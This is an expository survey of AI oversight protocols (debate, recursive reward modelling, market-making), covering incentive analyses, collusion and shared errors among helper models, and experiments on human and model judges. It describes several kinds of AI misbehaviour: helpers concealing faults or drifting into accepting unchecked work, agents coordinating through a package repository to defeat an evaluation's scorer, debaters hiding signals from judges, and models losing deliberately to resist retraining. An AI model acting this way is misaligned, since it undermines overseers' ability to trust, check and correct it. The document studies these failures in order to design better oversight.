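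Ordinary human feedback works this way, because the rater reads an answer and then scores it. A helper in recursive reward modelling is in a similar position if a person rates each report right after reading it. Asking the person to rate only accuracy wouldn't help, since the claim is true. Another helper might supply the context, but only if the developers have given it that job. Even then, the first helper loses reward only if the person waits for the second report before rating the first.

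In debate, the opponent has a direct reason to supply the context, because a debater arguing that the program won't crash gains when the judge's estimate falls from 0.4 to 0.2. In market-making, the next trader can earn a reward for the same shift. A market-maker that has learned to expect this will move its prediction only to 0.2 when it sees the claim, so the first trader gains nothing by holding the context back.

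### Paying at the end

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose to delay the reward. Copies of one model contribute information in turn, until the next copy expects that nothing it could add would be worth the cost. After each contribution, the judge notes what it would now decide. At the end, the judge uses everything it has learned to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision:

$$R_n = \mathbb{E}\,[\,U(d_n)-U(d_{n-1}) \mid \text{everything revealed}\,] - c_n$$

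Here $d_n$ is the decision after $n$ contributions, $U$ is the value of a decision, and $c_n$ is the cost of the contribution. They call this the marginal-value mechanism. In the example, the judge ends at 0.2 and uses that probability to value both steps (ignoring costs):

| Contribution | Judge's estimate | Reward if paid immediately | Reward if paid at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.31 | −0.05 |
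| Context, added later | 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Claim and context together | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the first helper makes only the claim, another copy will add the context and the first will lose 0.05. It does better to give both and earn 0.04.

The mechanism extends market-making from forecasts to any kind of decision. It also corrects a weakness in the original design, which rewards the trader for the size of the shift it causes. That reward is never negative, so the trader gains even from a claim that moves the forecast in the wrong direction.

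Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also find that, in equilibrium, the first helper gives information that nobody can profitably overturn, because any reply that did so would itself be open to a successful reply. All the later helpers stay silent. If several contributions meet this condition, the first helper chooses the one the judge values most on reading it.

This silence does not guarantee that the judge has decided correctly, because a true claim may cost too much to defend. In the paper's counterexample, the judge chooses between two options, such as keeping an old program that at first seems worth 1 and switching to a new one that seems worth 0. A low-cost piece of evidence swaps these values, and a low-cost rebuttal swaps them back. Only a test that costs 100 can show that the rebuttal is wrong and the new program is better.

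A helper that offers the evidence can expect another copy to rebut it and leave it with a reward of about −1. Running the test would gain 1 and cost 100, so nobody would do it. The helper therefore says nothing and the judge keeps the old program. If the new program were worth 1,000 more than the old one, the test would be worth running. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the judge's loss can't exceed some measure of the cost of defending the right answer, but have not done so.

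Debate has a similar problem when the judge has time for only a few statements. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study debates in which both sides reveal true facts to a judge who updates correctly. They leave out lies because a debater gains nothing by lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can check it. Each debater's reward depends on how much closer its answer is to the judge's final belief than its opponent's answer is. If each side has at least as many turns as there are relevant facts, either side can reveal all of them, so the true answer wins.

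With fewer turns, there is no such guarantee. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of ten switches are on, each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and each debater can reveal nine facts. The honest debater reveals nine switches, and the opponent reveals only unrelated facts. The judge doesn't know the tenth switch, so it still thinks the two answers are equally likely. A debater that had answered "50%" would beat one that gave the right answer. Kovařík and Carey point out that their simple model captures both this incentive to stall and the incentive to confuse the judge.

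Recursive reward modelling may also give helpers too little reason to mention a fact that matters several levels up. In an example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, a buyer of information can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes. One seller offers the information that legumes are toxic, and another that rice is unhealthy. A third seller, who advises on which information to buy, knows that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer uses this fact only to choose between the other sellers, the buyer won't have it when choosing the meal, and will eat rice although boiled legumes would be best.

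A helper in an RRM tree might likewise earn its reward for helping a person assess another helper's report, even though what it knows matters more for the final rating. The paper solves this in information markets by keeping everything the buyer has bought available for later decisions. It treats the simpler arrangement as adequate when all the sellers know the same things, as copies of one AI model might, but helpers in RRM examine different things.

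### Forecasts that change the outcome

Market-making also depends on the market-maker's honesty. The market-maker's loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. This result normally assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

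The market-maker's forecast can affect the outcome in at least two ways. The trader chooses arguments that will shift the forecast, so the forecast helps determine what the judge reads. The trader may also quote the market-maker's predictions to the judge, as in Hubinger's method for adding a long list of numbers. Hubinger acknowledges in a footnote to *AI safety via market making* that a prediction can affect whether it comes true.

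Researchers call such forecasts performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability $p$ of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the actual probability becomes

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}\left(p-\tfrac{1}{10}\right)\left(p-\tfrac{3}{5}\right)\left(p-\tfrac{9}{10}\right)$$

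A forecast is honest if it is still right after readers have reacted to it, so that $f(p)=p$. Only 10%, 60% and 90% meet this condition. With the logarithmic score, where higher is better, the formula gives these results:

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | −0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.25 |

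The AI's best forecast is about 97%, which is slightly dishonest and makes a run very likely. The AI gains nothing from the run itself, but near-certain outcomes are easier to predict. Similarly, an accurate market-maker has a loss of about 0.20 if the judge ends at 0.95 and about 0.67 if the judge ends at 0.6. A market-maker that took its own influence into account would therefore steer the judge towards certainty, whichever way the judge decided.

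Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where the only honest forecast doesn't score best, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as the developers like, provided there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. However, a mistake near a probability of two thirds may then be penalised exponentially more than the same mistake near one half, which would make the model hard to train. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier constructed a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation in a theoretical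 model that also includes audits. With three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given amount of influence. This matters for open questions, where the market-maker has to predict which of many possible answers the judge will write.

The training method may matter more than the scoring rule. A procedure can treat each outcome as given, move the forecast towards it, publish the new forecast and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this converges on an honest forecast. The bank example has two honest forecasts, one of which causes a bank run. Training would settle at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above 60%.

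Ordinary training of a market-maker would work much like this, because it compares each forecast with the judge's final view and treats that view as fixed. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) lists several ways a model might still learn to exploit its influence. The model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might repeatedly keep whichever models predict best. A model trained only on past events might also generalise badly to a setting where it can affect what happens.

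### Making forecasters compete

Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one group, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right, because patients predicted to have a 90% risk get extra care, which lowers their risk to 20%, while those predicted to have a 20% risk don't get it, so their risk is 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which leaves the patients without extra care.

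The hospital could instead ask for the risk under each option. That would remove the contradiction, but the forecaster could still influence the choice. In an example that Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the better action, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that the better action has only a 20% chance but reports the other accurately, the decision-maker takes the worse action. The forecaster's expected score then rises to −0.56, because the outcome of that action is easier to predict.

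Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the average score of the others. Steering the decision-maker towards a predictable action then raises every forecaster's score equally, so none gains a higher reward. The decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster forecasts 20% and the other honestly forecasts 50%, the decision-maker still takes the better action. The dishonest forecaster scores −0.92 and the honest one −0.69, so the dishonest forecaster's reward is −0.22.

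Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. The rule gives a strict incentive for honesty only about the action taken, although a very inaccurate forecast for another action can also reduce a forecaster's reward. No other kind of scoring rule that treats all actions and outcomes alike can give the same guarantee. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

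Hudson tested this in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, models became better at predicting the chosen action but worse at predicting the actions overall, because they learned to influence the choice. The decision-maker's results stopped improving sooner and at a lower level. Competition prevented models from learning to influence the choice, and it also reversed this behaviour in models that had already learned it. The competitors were two predictions from one model, with different parts of the network randomly switched off for each. This is encouraging because the proof requires forecasters with the same information, while the two predictions came from slightly different networks.

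Hudson has pointed to market-making as a related case, in which agents make predictions but can also influence the outcome. Applying joint scoring to market-making would require training at least two market-makers. They would also have to predict what the judge would conclude under each possible response to their forecasts, because competition alone doesn't stop a forecaster from gaining by making its own prediction come true. The result would look more like debate, except that the agents would compete over forecasts instead of arguments.

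### Measuring the advantage of honesty

A judge who simply trusts a mostly truthful consultant can be accurate without giving the consultant any incentive to be honest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues define the agent score difference to measure how much a model gains by being honest. It compares two probabilities from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. Judge accuracy measures the same thing only in a debate where identical models speak simultaneously, because the judge then reads the same transcript whichever debater the experimenters are scoring.

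For their experiment, they used a version of the measure without logarithms, which avoids infinite scores. It works out as twice the gap between the two probabilities, so its highest possible value is 2. The results, for one judge and 100 school mathematics questions, were:

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Gap between the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
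| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no reply (a stand-in for RLHF) | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate favoured honest answers the most, but only slightly more than the judge alone did. In simultaneous debate, the judge gave the true answer an average probability of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 without any arguments. Longer debates did not significantly improve the results, perhaps because the questions were too simple to need them. Debate favoured honest answers more when the debaters were more persuasive, but consultancy showed no clear trend.

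These results depend on how well the models could imitate a dishonest one. They argued for whichever answer the experimenters assigned, and nobody trained them to find the lie that would earn the highest reward. An average can also hide a few questions on which lying earns a very high reward, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest measuring the worst cases as well.

They did not test recursive reward modelling or market-making. For RRM, a similar experiment could compare the ratings a helper gets for reporting a fault and for hiding it. Gho and colleagues measured only accuracy in their trial of market-making, so their results don't show whether a trader would have earned more by telling the truth.

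### Misleading with true statements

Even if a protocol makes the right answer win, the winner may have several honest ways to argue for it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater can prove that it is, but also tries to persuade the judge that neglected maintenance caused the damage, by choosing evidence that hints at this. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms an opinion about the cause, which nobody debated.

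The opponent has little reason to object, because its reward depends only on whether the bridge is unsafe. Disputing the hint would use a turn without changing the verdict. The debater can therefore pursue its second aim without penalty, as long as it still wins often enough.

Holland and colleagues analyse how a debater could pass on a hidden yes-or-no fact in one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate protocols for limited models. In this protocol, a debater estimates a probability at each step of a long computation, and can signal the fact by shifting every estimate slightly up for "yes" or slightly down for "no". If the shift, $\Delta$, is small enough, the opponent can't successfully challenge any single estimate and the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. Over $T$ steps, the information that reaches the judge grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$, until the transcript reveals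 most of the hidden fact.

The theorem covers only very small shifts. When the final result is only slightly sensitive to errors at each step ($K=1$ in the protocol's terms), the shift can be at most 1/2,400. At that limit, the computation would need about 5.8 million steps for $\Delta^2T$ to reach 1. This estimate is rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors, but it suggests that this method would be slow in a short debate.

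A debater could pass on information faster by choosing among correct answers. In another of the paper's examples, a program searches a list for any marked item. If three quarters of the marked items are in the first half, a random search will return one from that half three quarters of the time. Any marked item is a correct answer, but the one returned gives the observer a clue about where the others are. A program that chose where to look could make the clue stronger without giving a wrong answer.

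As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a consistent bias over many steps. With a window of 100 steps, the judge can accept a challenge to a bias one tenth the size needed to challenge a single estimate. In their theorem, an unbiased debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose bias is large enough for this test to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has more work to do as the window grows. Because the test is for errors that all go in the same direction, it would also miss a debater that chose its evidence selectively but reported every probability correctly.

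The analysis measures how much the transcript reveals, not how much it misleads the judge. The judge may welcome some of what it reveals, such as why the bridge is unsafe. The danger comes when the debater's choice of evidence leads the judge to a false belief or influences a later decision. Holland and colleagues suggest a way to measure distorted beliefs but do not analyse that measure. They also cite experiments in which language models manipulated beliefs without making directly false claims.

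A helper in recursive reward modelling has at least as much freedom as a debater, because it can choose what to include in a summary and no opponent reads it. If the person rates the report on whether it helps with the assigned question, a slant on some other matter does not lower the helper's reward. In market-making, a trader can also slant its arguments while it moves the forecast. After training, the user of a yes-or-no market-maker sees only a number, so the market-maker has little opportunity to slant what the user reads. A market-maker that writes explanations has more opportunity, although training penalises it for departing from what the judge would have written.

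## Collusion and shared errors among the helpers

All three protocols rely on one model to report what another has missed or hidden. Suppose a policy changes a payment system so that some customers pay twice, and a helper reports no faults. The helper may have detected the error and not reported it in order to get the change approved, which is deliberate collusion. It may have stopped checking because approving the policy's work usually earns a good reward. This leniency can develop without a plan, either while the models train together or while they work together with a lasting memory. Or the helper may have checked carefully but missed the error for the same reason that the policy made it, which is a shared error.

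In each case the judge reads the same clean report and approves the change, but the remedies differ:

| Cause | What the helper knows | What might expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate collusion | Some customers will pay twice | Another helper that gains by reporting it |
| Drift into leniency | Nothing, because it hasn't checked | Rewards for evidence of a check |
| Shared error | It has checked and sees no fault | A helper or a test with different blind spots |

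AI agents have already cooperated to defeat a check. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026 with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents used a software package repository as a shared message board and coordinated an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluator METR found that they were trying to make the scoring program pass tasks that could not be solved. The incident shows that developers can't assume models will stay isolated just because the rules require it. However, nobody had assigned these agents to check each other, so it is not an example of a debater betraying its role.

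### What a pair of models can gain

In debate, the two debaters' rewards always add up to 1, so they cannot raise their total in a single round, whatever they tell the judge. They cannot raise it over repeated rounds either. Two debaters who take turns losing earn a total of 10 over ten debates, the same as two honest ones.

The constant sum also means that collusion doesn't reduce the pair's total reward. If both debaters have a reason outside the game to want the judge to accept a false answer, one can argue badly for the truth, and the reward it loses goes to the other. Extra reward terms can let both debaters gain from colluding. For example, if long statements are penalised, both can benefit by saying little. In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic may agree with its opponent and both can win, so both can gain when the critic endorses a wrong answer that the judge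 then accepts.

In recursive reward modelling, a helper and the policy can both benefit from a generous evaluation. Suppose a person confirms a real fault, such as the double charge, only 70% of the time because the evidence is hard to follow, but accepts 90% of reports that find no fault. If the helper's reward is 1 for an accepted report and 0 for a rejected one, its expected reward is 0.7 for reporting the double charge and 0.9 for leaving it out. Leaving it out might also raise the policy's rating from 0.3 to 0.9, so both gain without any agreement between them. Developers could counter this by planting known faults and penalising helpers that miss them, much as contractors hid bugs to test CriticGPT. They could also reward a helper when the policy's work fails, but that would make the method close to debate.

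In market-making, the total reward depends on how the forecast moves. Suppose the judge will end at 0.6. An accurate market-maker says 0.6 from the start, and the trader earns nothing because it has nothing to shift. If the market-maker says 0.5 and moves to 0.6 after the trader's argument, its first forecast costs 0.693 nats instead of 0.673. It loses about 0.02 and the trader gains 0.1. Hubinger's proposal does not include this calculation, but it follows from the two losses he defined:

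| First forecast | Market-maker's extra loss | Trader's gain | Change for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.10 | +0.08 |
| 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.23 | +0.12 |
| 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.40 | +0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |

Small deviations always pay the pair jointly, unless the judge will be completely certain. If the first forecast is off by a small amount $\delta$, the trader gains $\delta$ and the market-maker's extra loss is about

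$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p^*(1-p^*)}$$

where $p^*$ is the judge's final probability. Halving $\delta$ halves the gain but divides the cost by four. Nats and probabilities are different units, so the totals in the table depend on how developers weight the two losses. Whatever the weights, a small enough deviation still pays.

The pair could also move the forecast back and forth between 0.5 and 0.6. The trader would gain another 0.1 from each swing, while the market-maker would lose 0.02 only on every second forecast. Under the stopping rule in the experiment by Gho and colleagues, such a forecast would count as settled after three judgements. Gho and colleagues did not train their models on the rewards, so the models had no opportunity to learn this strategy.

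Colluding would increase the market-maker's own loss, so a market-maker that cares only about that loss has no reason to collude. Hubinger's check for myopia might not catch one that does collude, because the judge relies on the market-maker's help to carry out the check.

### An open-ended series of helpers

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that any fixed number of helpers might collude to maximise their total reward when the game is not zero-sum. Their remedy is to let more copies of the model join as long as any of them expects to profit. Under their marginal-value mechanism, a newcomer can earn a reward by exposing what the others have hidden.

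In the example of a claim and its missing context, the two helpers earn −0.05 and 0.09 if the second supplies the context, a total of 0.04. If the second helper says nothing and the process ends there, the first earns 0.31. The pair therefore earns 0.27 more when the second helper stays silent, which is enough to compensate it for the 0.09 it gives up.

A third helper can spoil this by supplying the context and taking the 0.09 for itself. If the helpers could share their rewards, the first would have to give at least 0.09 to every helper that could supply the context, and keeping four of them silent would take more than the first gains from their silence.

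The openness that deters collusion also discourages true claims that are easy to rebut but hard to defend. The argument that openness deters collusion is informal, not a theorem. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's equilibrium proof assumes that each helper maximises its own reward, which rules out collusion. The later helpers stay silent in that equilibrium, but the judge would see the same silence if all the helpers were colluding or if none of them knew the missing context. The helpers in their model are copies with the same information, so adding more of them does not correct an error they share.

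### Agents that stop checking each other

Luo and colleagues studied the drift into leniency with a game designed by Shi and colleagues. Two copies of a model play ten episodes. In each, both solve a task, exchange short messages, and then accept or reject the other's answer. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete work log. The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but an agent can send only five messages of 200 characters, so the complete log never arrives and the agents should always reject. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth, and each writes a private note that it can read later.

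This feedback is accurate, but it leads the agents to break the rule. About 87% of the answers are correct, so an agent that always rejects learns that most of its verdicts were wrong. Shi and colleagues found that agents began accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of interactions, across ten models. Of 100 Qwen3.6 agents, 98 wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without evidence. No training took place during these interactions, so helpers already in use could develop the same habit if they keep a memory of past work.

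Penalising agents for approving bad work is a fragile solution. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1, with an extra penalty $\lambda$ for accepting incorrect work. If a proportion $p$ of the work is correct, accepting blindly still pays better than rejecting whenever

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

The penalty therefore has to exceed about 11 when 87% of the work is correct, 36 at 95% and 196 at 99%. The incentive to approve work without checking it grows as the agents become more competent.

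Luo and colleagues instead made the reward depend on whether the agent had the log. An agent lost 1 point for accepting work without the log, got 0 for rejecting work without it, and could earn 1 point only by judging correctly with it. After fewer than 200 training interactions, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable change in how well they did their own tasks. The trained agents still accepted work when the log did arrive. They also did not accept work without the log when paired with an untrained agent that did.

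Most of the work that the agents accepted was correct, so the 65.0% is not an error rate. The method also needs evidence that a program can verify, here by comparing the messages with the log. A helper that examines a research paper for RRM can rarely offer such exact evidence, but it may get the same misleading feedback. If 87% of papers are sound, a helper that reports no faults without reading them will be right 87% of the time. A critic in debate has no incentive to do this, because it gets more reward when the judge rejects the work.

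### Writing the criteria and doing the work

Leniency can also develop in training when one model writes the grading criteria and then does the work. There is a good reason to let the criteria change, because a fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), when a rubric failed to separate a group of answers, it was almost always because every answer met every criterion.

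If the policy writes the new criteria, however, it can raise its score by making them easy. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a rubric and then an answer, and rewarded it partly for meeting its own criteria, as judged by a separate model. To discourage short, trivial rubrics, they added a reward that is highest for ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. The model could still write ten trivial criteria, but training on its own rubrics alone worked at least as well as training on the reference rubrics alone. The best results came after about 90 training steps, so the problem might still appear with much longer training.

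*$V_1$* (2026) warns of a different failure when a model learns to solve problems and verify solutions at the same time. The verifier earns a reward for recognising wrong solutions, so the solver may start producing empty ones, which earn it nothing but are very easy to recognise as wrong. As in the market-making calculation, one role gives up reward and the other gains it.

Lyu and colleagues expected a similar problem in their recursive agents, where the same weights write a rubric for each subtask and then carry out the subtask. They reasoned that if the reward for the whole task also trained the rubric writer, the two abilities could adapt to each other and inflate the scores without improving the work. So they instead trained the rubric writer to score verified successes above verified failures, and fixed each rubric before work on the subtask began. They did not measure how much inflation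 this prevented.

One experiment also rewarded the rubric writer for spreading the scores of different attempts widely, whether or not the better scores went to successful attempts. A rubric that ranked every attempt in reverse order would have received the same reward for its spread. Adding this reward lowered the success rate in the crafting game from 74.8% to 65.8%.

*EvoRubric* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps a fixed set of criteria in the reward for answers and adds new ones during training. The new criteria come from the batch of criteria that agrees best with the others. One model writes all the batches, so their agreement is weak evidence if they share a mistake. Recursive reward modelling would have the same problem if a model that shared the policy's parameters also proposed what the judge should check.

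### Mistakes in common

Adding helpers improves oversight only if they make different mistakes. Suppose every copy of a reviewer misses the same 5% of faults, and each copy also misses a tenth of the rest by chance. One copy then misses 14.5% of all faults and two together miss 6.0%, but ten still miss 5%. If reviewers with the same 14.5% miss rate made independent mistakes, two together would miss 2.1% and three would miss 0.3%.

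In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. More capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes, so choosing helpers from different companies may give less protection as models improve.

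A judge's preference for its own output is the clearest case of this bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own writing from that of people and other models more often than chance. When they fine-tuned models to do this better, the models' preference for their own writing also grew. The models are now old, but the result suggests that hiding the author's name from an AI judge is not enough to prevent this bias.

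Self-preference affects the protocols differently. If both debaters are copies of the judge, self-preference gives neither an obvious advantage, but it could decide a debate between two different models. In recursive reward modelling, an AI judge could overrate work by its own copies at every level of the tree. In market-making, the market-maker would learn to predict the judge's bias along with the rest of its opinion.

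Using very different models as helpers would reduce shared errors, but could leave the helpers badly matched. That could be a problem for methods such as prover-estimator debate and Hudson's competing forecasters, which rely on models with much the same knowledge.

Adding human judges doesn't guarantee independence either. UK AISI notes that people's biases are highly correlated over time and between judges. Its open research problems include how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent, and it asks whether scalable oversight could help settle such questions.

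### Looking beyond the current reward

Helpers can make the same errors without any motive, and ordinary rewards can make them lenient. To collude across rounds, however, a model has to give up reward now for the sake of something that happens later or to another model.

A model that looks this far ahead might also try to protect its goals from training. If it believes one answer is right but knows that training rewards another, it could give the rewarded answer so that training changes it less. The same reasoning could preserve bad goals as well as ones its developers wanted.

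A debater that isn't myopic could deliberately lose to keep training from changing it. If the other debater were a copy with the same aim, the pair would lose no reward in total. The myopia that debate and market-making require would rule out such reasoning.

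## How reliable human and model judges are

Even honest helpers are of little use if the judge misreads them. Researchers mostly test judges by prompting existing models to argue in front of a judge and counting how often the verdict matches the ground truth. In these tests they don't train the debaters on the verdicts, so the judges don't face arguments optimised to persuade them. They also measure accuracy rather than the agent score difference, so the results don't show directly whether a model would have scored higher by being honest.

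The first experiments mostly used QuALITY, a reading test with long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer its hard questions. In 2023, however, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. Khan and colleagues also hid the text from the judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, more persuasive debaters helped them further, and human judges outperformed model judges under every protocol. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) then included mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which nothing was hidden, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The earlier gains had come mainly from passages that the judge could not otherwise see.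 An overseer of advanced AI may instead be able to see all the work but unable to tell whether it is right.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case with programs and puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer argued alone. The programs were solutions to 976 competitive programming problems. The puzzles were the 120 in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, which tests abstract reasoning and requires the solver to fill in a grid exactly right.

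A judge that accepts everything looks accurate when most solutions are right, so the researchers used a score called macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of solutions that rightly received the verdict, $FP$ the number that wrongly received it, and $FN$ the number that should have received it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 74% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts them all is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 0.43, because its F1 for "incorrect" is zero.

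The last column of the table gives the gain in macro-F1 from debate, in percentage points:

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
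| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, which improved its verdicts under consultancy and hardly changed them under debate. The lower figure is the safer estimate. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right ones as before. On the code tasks, consultancy did not match debate even with a second independent consultant, so the benefit did not come just from more computing power.

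Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims for itself.

The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but were right 76% to 91% of the time when they checked solutions. This gap was also large in the two pairings where debate failed, so easier checking was not enough for debate to work. In those pairings, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge in classifying solutions. The critic gpt-oss-120B was slightly worse than its smaller judge, and Qwen3.5-35B was only 0.7 points better than Qwen3-4B.

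The same two judges also did less of their own checking when a critic was present. gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy and 31% under debate. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67% and 53%. Both tended to summarise the critic's opinion and treat it as testimony. The other three judges did their own checking in at least 88% of cases under both protocols.

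This explanation is only a promising hypothesis, because the experiment tested just five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show how much each matters, or whether more capable models do better at everything. The debater and the judge also came from the same developer in every pairing, so self-preference may have made some judges too ready to accept the proposer's work.

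In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's own, so developers could have got labels of about the same quality by asking the critic directly. Developers need the judge when they can't trust the critic, but these critics could agree with correct answers, and no one had told them to defend false ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a judge can learn from a sincere expert than that it can tell when an expert is misleading it.

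Removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts in these pairings unchanged. A critic that has found an input on which a program fails can report it in one message, which may be why the rebuttals made so little difference. Rebuttals might matter more for questions that take many steps to settle.

### People and models judging the same claims

Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one debate, Claude Opus 4.5 argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, while a second copy argued that the government had only funded research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Each debater had three turns of up to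 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

The five experiments with people produced 507 judgements. Two of the experiments compare debate with consultancy most directly:

| | Consultancy | Debate |
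|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 92 |
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 people | 19 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 people | 4 people |
| Average confidence | 57 to 73 | 58 to 68 |

The improvement under debate was statistically significant. Consultancy raised judges' confidence more than debate did, but it did not improve their accuracy.

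The result is weaker evidence that debate makes people reliable judges. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It finished about nine points ahead, but the samples were small, and the margin of error on that difference is roughly 15 points either way. A final accuracy of 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing. People who began with a false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy, so most of them still chose the false statement after hearing the case against it.

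Prior beliefs may also have affected earlier research. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*) reanalysed work that had seemed to show a benefit from a simple oversight protocol, and they warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors.

People's confidence partly predicted whether they were right. In pooled data from the debates, 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75. An overseer could act on the confident judgements and send the rest for further review, although only a minority would reach that threshold.

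Model judges had mixed results. The table shows how often each was right when the researchers had not told it what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
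| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

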